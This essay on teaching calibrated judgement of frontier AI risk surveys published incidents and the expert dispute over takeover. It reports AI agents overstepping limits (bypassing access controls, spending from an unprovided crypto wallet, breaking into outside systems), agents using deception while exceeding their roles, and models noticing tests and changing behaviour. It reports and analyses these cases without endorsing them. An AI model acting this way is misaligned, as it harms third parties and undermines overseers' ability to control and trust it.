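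A weakness of this reasoning is that anyone can raise everybody else's estimate by naming a large number. A figure's weight should therefore depend on the argument behind it. Still, two careful people could reasonably settle on 2% and 15% after reading the same evidence.

To have a calibrated understanding of frontier AI risk, a learner needs to know what researchers have established, what they dispute, and what nobody knows. She also needs to know who is making each claim, what they stand to gain, and what should change her mind.

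### What is established

AI agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes, and developers have published examples. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing such cases and included six reports. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model was blocked on a government website, bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to complete a task. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether they should.

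Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

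How common such behavior is depends heavily on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access, its usual safeguards against hacking were off, and hacking was the task. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of models in the company's own tests and training. The search found only four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems or done something as serious.

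A pupil who hears only "9 in 43" will be far more alarmed than one who hears only "4 in 481 million." Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use, because the first comes from a test of hacking skill and the second includes a huge number of tasks that gave the model little chance to misbehave.

None of this amounts to a takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). The wallet payment was low on both scales, where a takeover would be extreme. Anthropic says that in the four break-ins, Claude did not stray from its assigned exercise, work with other agents or try to hide evidence. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

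Other agents have hidden what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted role and used some form of deception.

There is also good evidence that AI research has sped up at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The whole range is above 1, so a learner can be much surer that progress has sped up than that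 its pace has doubled. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up is even more tentative.

### What is disputed

Informed people disagree about what this faster progress will lead to. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an individual trying to stop the US military.

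Christiano argues that AI is already speeding up AI research, so it could soon produce superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything. He puts the chance of this within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down, and told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point in the process. He thinks slowing down at that stage would be hard because the companies' security is weak and others could steal the systems or the methods for building them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he estimates a near 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years if AI companies don't take active steps to prevent it.

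Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They want a broad set of defenses, in which making society more resilient matters as much as making models behave.

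Kapoor and Narayanan's position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant here.

The two sides disagree on two main points. One is whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. METR's estimate doesn't settle this, because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI is improving rapidly at those.

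Experts also disagree about whether slow institutions offer any protection against a superintelligent system. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt AI, but Christiano fears losing control during development, before anyone outside the company uses the system. Kapoor and colleagues object to treating superintelligence as all-powerful, because doing so assumes there are no practical obstacles. Nobody has observed such a system, so both sides are extrapolating.

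*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. The two views rest on different ideas of how AI affects the world, so an average of their predictions might describe a future that neither idea makes likely. Learners would do better to ask which idea fits new evidence than to average the predictions.

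### What nobody knows

A question is disputed when informed people give different answers, and unknown when even the people closest to it can't give one. For example, nobody knows how well a model's behavior in tests predicts its behavior elsewhere. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can become aware they are being tested and change their behavior. If so, a model could pass a test either because it is safe or because it noticed the test.

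It is also unknown how much misbehavior goes unnoticed. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it published in mid-October months after they happened. Outsiders know less, because the company doesn't publish everything it finds. Its agents made over 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, and OpenAI did not disclose this before researchers and Reuters revealed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said the case was similar to ones it had already shared.

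More access would help, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the confidential evidence, which had several plausible readings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

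### Who says what, and what they stand to gain

Almost everyone who knows a lot about frontier AI has some stake in how the public sees it. That doesn't make their claims false, but knowing about that stake helps a learner decide which claims need independent support.

| Who | What could bias them | What counts in their favor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It chooses which of its cases to publish | The cases it publishes are embarrassing |
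| Anthropic | It judges how serious its own incidents are | It kept searching after its first scan and reported another case |
| METR | It needs companies' cooperation, and Anthropic could redact its report | It took no payment from Anthropic and has criticized the company's risk reports |
| Christiano | He has spent much of his career on this danger and runs an organization devoted to it | His warning is awkward for OpenAI, whose foundation has him on its board |
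| Kapoor and colleagues | They are starting a research group based on their view, and two of them are writing a book about it | They plan to keep repeating a test that could prove them wrong |

A claim is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Nobody at OpenAI gains from admitting that a model spent a stranger's cryptocurrency. But Anthropic benefits from describing the impact of its own incidents as minimal, so a careful reader would want an outsider to confirm that.

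Companies can also mislead without saying anything false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but most readers would have pictured a lower number.

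Two sources may also be less independent than they look. METR began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Its data on Anthropic are new evidence regardless of who collected them, but similar warnings from both organizations should count as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

### When to update

A learner should treat first reports as provisional. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, found in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, and one of those contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. By September the count was four, and the larger search is a reason to be more confident in that figure.

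She should also check when events happened and whether separate reports describe the same event. OpenAI's published cases rose from 6 to 19 in a month, but most of the 19 date from May or June. The increase shows that the company disclosed more, and is little evidence of whether its agents got worse. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026). The second document is a check on the first, but both describe one attack.

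It helps to decide in advance what would change one's mind. If expert reviewers begin accepting research papers written entirely by AI agents, Kapoor and colleagues' case for a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks weakens. If METR's later estimates fall back toward 1, so does the case for a rapid run-up to superintelligence. Outside reviews of company reports are also worth following, because reviewers can disagree with a company on specific points. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

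### Starting from what people already believe

Risk researchers have a method for deciding which facts to teach. Baruch Fischhoff, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models approach, which has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a map of how a danger arises and what can prevent it, based on what experts know.
2. They interview ordinary people with open questions, so that people can reveal beliefs the researchers hadn't thought of.
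3. They survey a larger group to find out how common those beliefs are.
4. They write material that fills the most important gaps and corrects the most harmful mistakes.
5. They test the material and revise it.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, shows why the interviews matter. It decays within days, and better ventilation usually solves the problem, but some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently. A leaflet that stressed only the cancer risk could have convinced them that testing was pointless.

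Researchers might find that people think the danger from AI begins when a company releases a model, but many of the published incidents happened during testing and internal use. People might also think a takeover would require a machine to become conscious or angry, while Christiano's definition requires only that AI systems pursue goals and that people can't stop them. These are guesses until somebody does the interviews.

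The method needs one change for frontier AI risk. Radon experts could draw a single map, but Christiano would draw a different map from Kapoor and colleagues. The material would have to show both maps and mark where they differ.

Even good material may not bring people closer to agreement. Many public campaigns assume that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, an idea that critics call the deficit model. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested it in a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans' views on climate change. The people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided along cultural lines rather than the most worried, perhaps because they were better at finding support for what their own group believed.

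The study was correlational, and other researchers have found that telling people how far climate scientists agree does shift beliefs a little. Teachers can't give a similar message about AI takeover, because experts disagree about it. Liberals and conservatives have begun to differ in how much they worry about AI, so a course might teach everyone the same facts and leave them just as divided. That wouldn't be a failure if each side got better at stating what is established and what the other side thinks.

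### How to test it

Teachers can test much of the knowledge and reasoning that should support a pupil's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, even though nobody can mark the estimate itself right or wrong.

Knowledge questions can cover the established facts. A fair test would mix true statements with some that exaggerate the danger and some that play it down, so that pupils couldn't score well just by being alarmed or complacent. For example, "Anthropic found that Claude tried to hide its break-ins" exaggerates the danger, while "OpenAI has published every incident it knows of" plays it down. Pupils could also say how sure they are of each answer, which would show whether they recognize when they don't know something.

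In a second kind of exercise, pupils get a claim and the evidence for it, and judge how much of the claim the evidence supports. Teachers can find plenty of examples in the news.

| Claim | Evidence | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said" (the subtitle of Wells's article) | The lecture's opening gives a "high risk" of takeover and calls it "reasonably likely many people would die" | These lines support a weaker claim |
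| Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago (AP (2026)) | METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks and has a wide range | Roughly right, but missing important limits |
| AI agents will never do real research | Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in Kapoor and colleagues' first tests | The evidence supports "not yet" at most |

Forecasts of events that will soon happen or not happen give pupils the feedback that catastrophes can't. A class might estimate the chance that OpenAI will publish another case it marks "critical" by a certain date, or that METR's next estimate for Anthropic will be above two. The teacher scores the answers later with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

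Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three of ten events happen. A pupil who said 10% every time scores 0.81 on each event that happened and 0.01 on each that didn't, for an average of 0.25. A pupil who said 30% every time scores 0.49 and 0.09, for an average of 0.21.

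| Pupil's forecasts | Brier score if three of ten events happen |
|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0.37 |
| 10% every time | 0.25 |
| 30% every time | 0.21 |
| 60% for the three that happen, 20% for the other seven | 0.08 |

The pupil who said 30% every time was right about how often such events happen, but couldn't tell which ones would happen. The last pupil could, so she easily got the best score even though her forecasts were too cautious in both directions. The score thus rewards both an accurate overall level of confidence and the ability to tell cases apart, and a person needs both to judge a chatbot's answers.

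Ten questions aren't enough to rank pupils reliably. If each event really has a 30% chance and the events are independent, then about 15% of the time no more than one of the ten will happen, and a pupil who always says 10% will beat one who always says 30%. A course would need dozens of questions, or could compare the averages of whole classes.

Forecasting questions also need careful wording, because the number of cases OpenAI publishes will depend partly on how open the company is. A pupil who forecasts small incidents well may still be badly wrong about catastrophes, so a good score is stronger evidence for her method than for her estimate of extinction risk.

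### Should laypeople just defer to experts?

Most people can't check METR's statistics, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so they are better off relying on specialists for technical facts. A pupil who wants to know whether METR analyzed its benchmarks properly should look for what other measurement experts think of the work, not try to redo it.

However, she would first have to choose which experts to defer to on the chance of a takeover. Someone who defers to Christiano will probably want AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for now, since he has said "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Someone who defers to Kapoor and colleagues will put more effort into reforming institutions and preparing society. Choosing sensibly between them requires much of the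 understanding that deference was supposed to replace. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert at forecasting it, and most AI researchers badly underestimated AI's recent progress in mathematics.

Experts also have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will burst, but the people who live below it should have a say in whether that chance is too high. If the median expert is right that an AI catastrophe is unlikely but possible, citizens still have to decide what they would give up to make it less likely.

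### Is teaching about risk a form of advocacy?

Teaching about frontier AI risk can become campaigning. The speaker at the Harvard event argued for one side, and newcomers' estimates of the risk rose without any sign that they had become more accurate. A school that ran such an event as a lesson would be campaigning, whatever its intentions. Even a balanced lesson suggests to pupils that the subject deserves their time. Leaving it out suggests that it doesn't, and the main official frameworks leave it out.

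The tests could help distinguish teaching from campaigning. Researchers could measure pupils' knowledge, forecasting and estimates of the chance of catastrophe before and after a course, and compare the changes with those of pupils who took a different course. If knowledge and forecasting scores improve while estimates move in both directions, the course has probably taught something. If nearly everyone's estimate rises by 20 points and the scores stay the same, it has persuaded them. The same is true of a course that lowers everyone's estimate without improving their scores, and a company selling AI would have more reason to write that kind.

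A course can still be one-sided when its scores are balanced, because teachers choose which facts to include. A break-in makes a better story than millions of uneventful transcripts, so pupils may remember the danger more vividly than the evidence that serious cases are rare. As a safeguard, people on each side could write the account of their own view and check the test questions about it. If Christiano and Kapoor both thought a pupil had described their position fairly, neither could easily accuse her teacher of taking the other's side.
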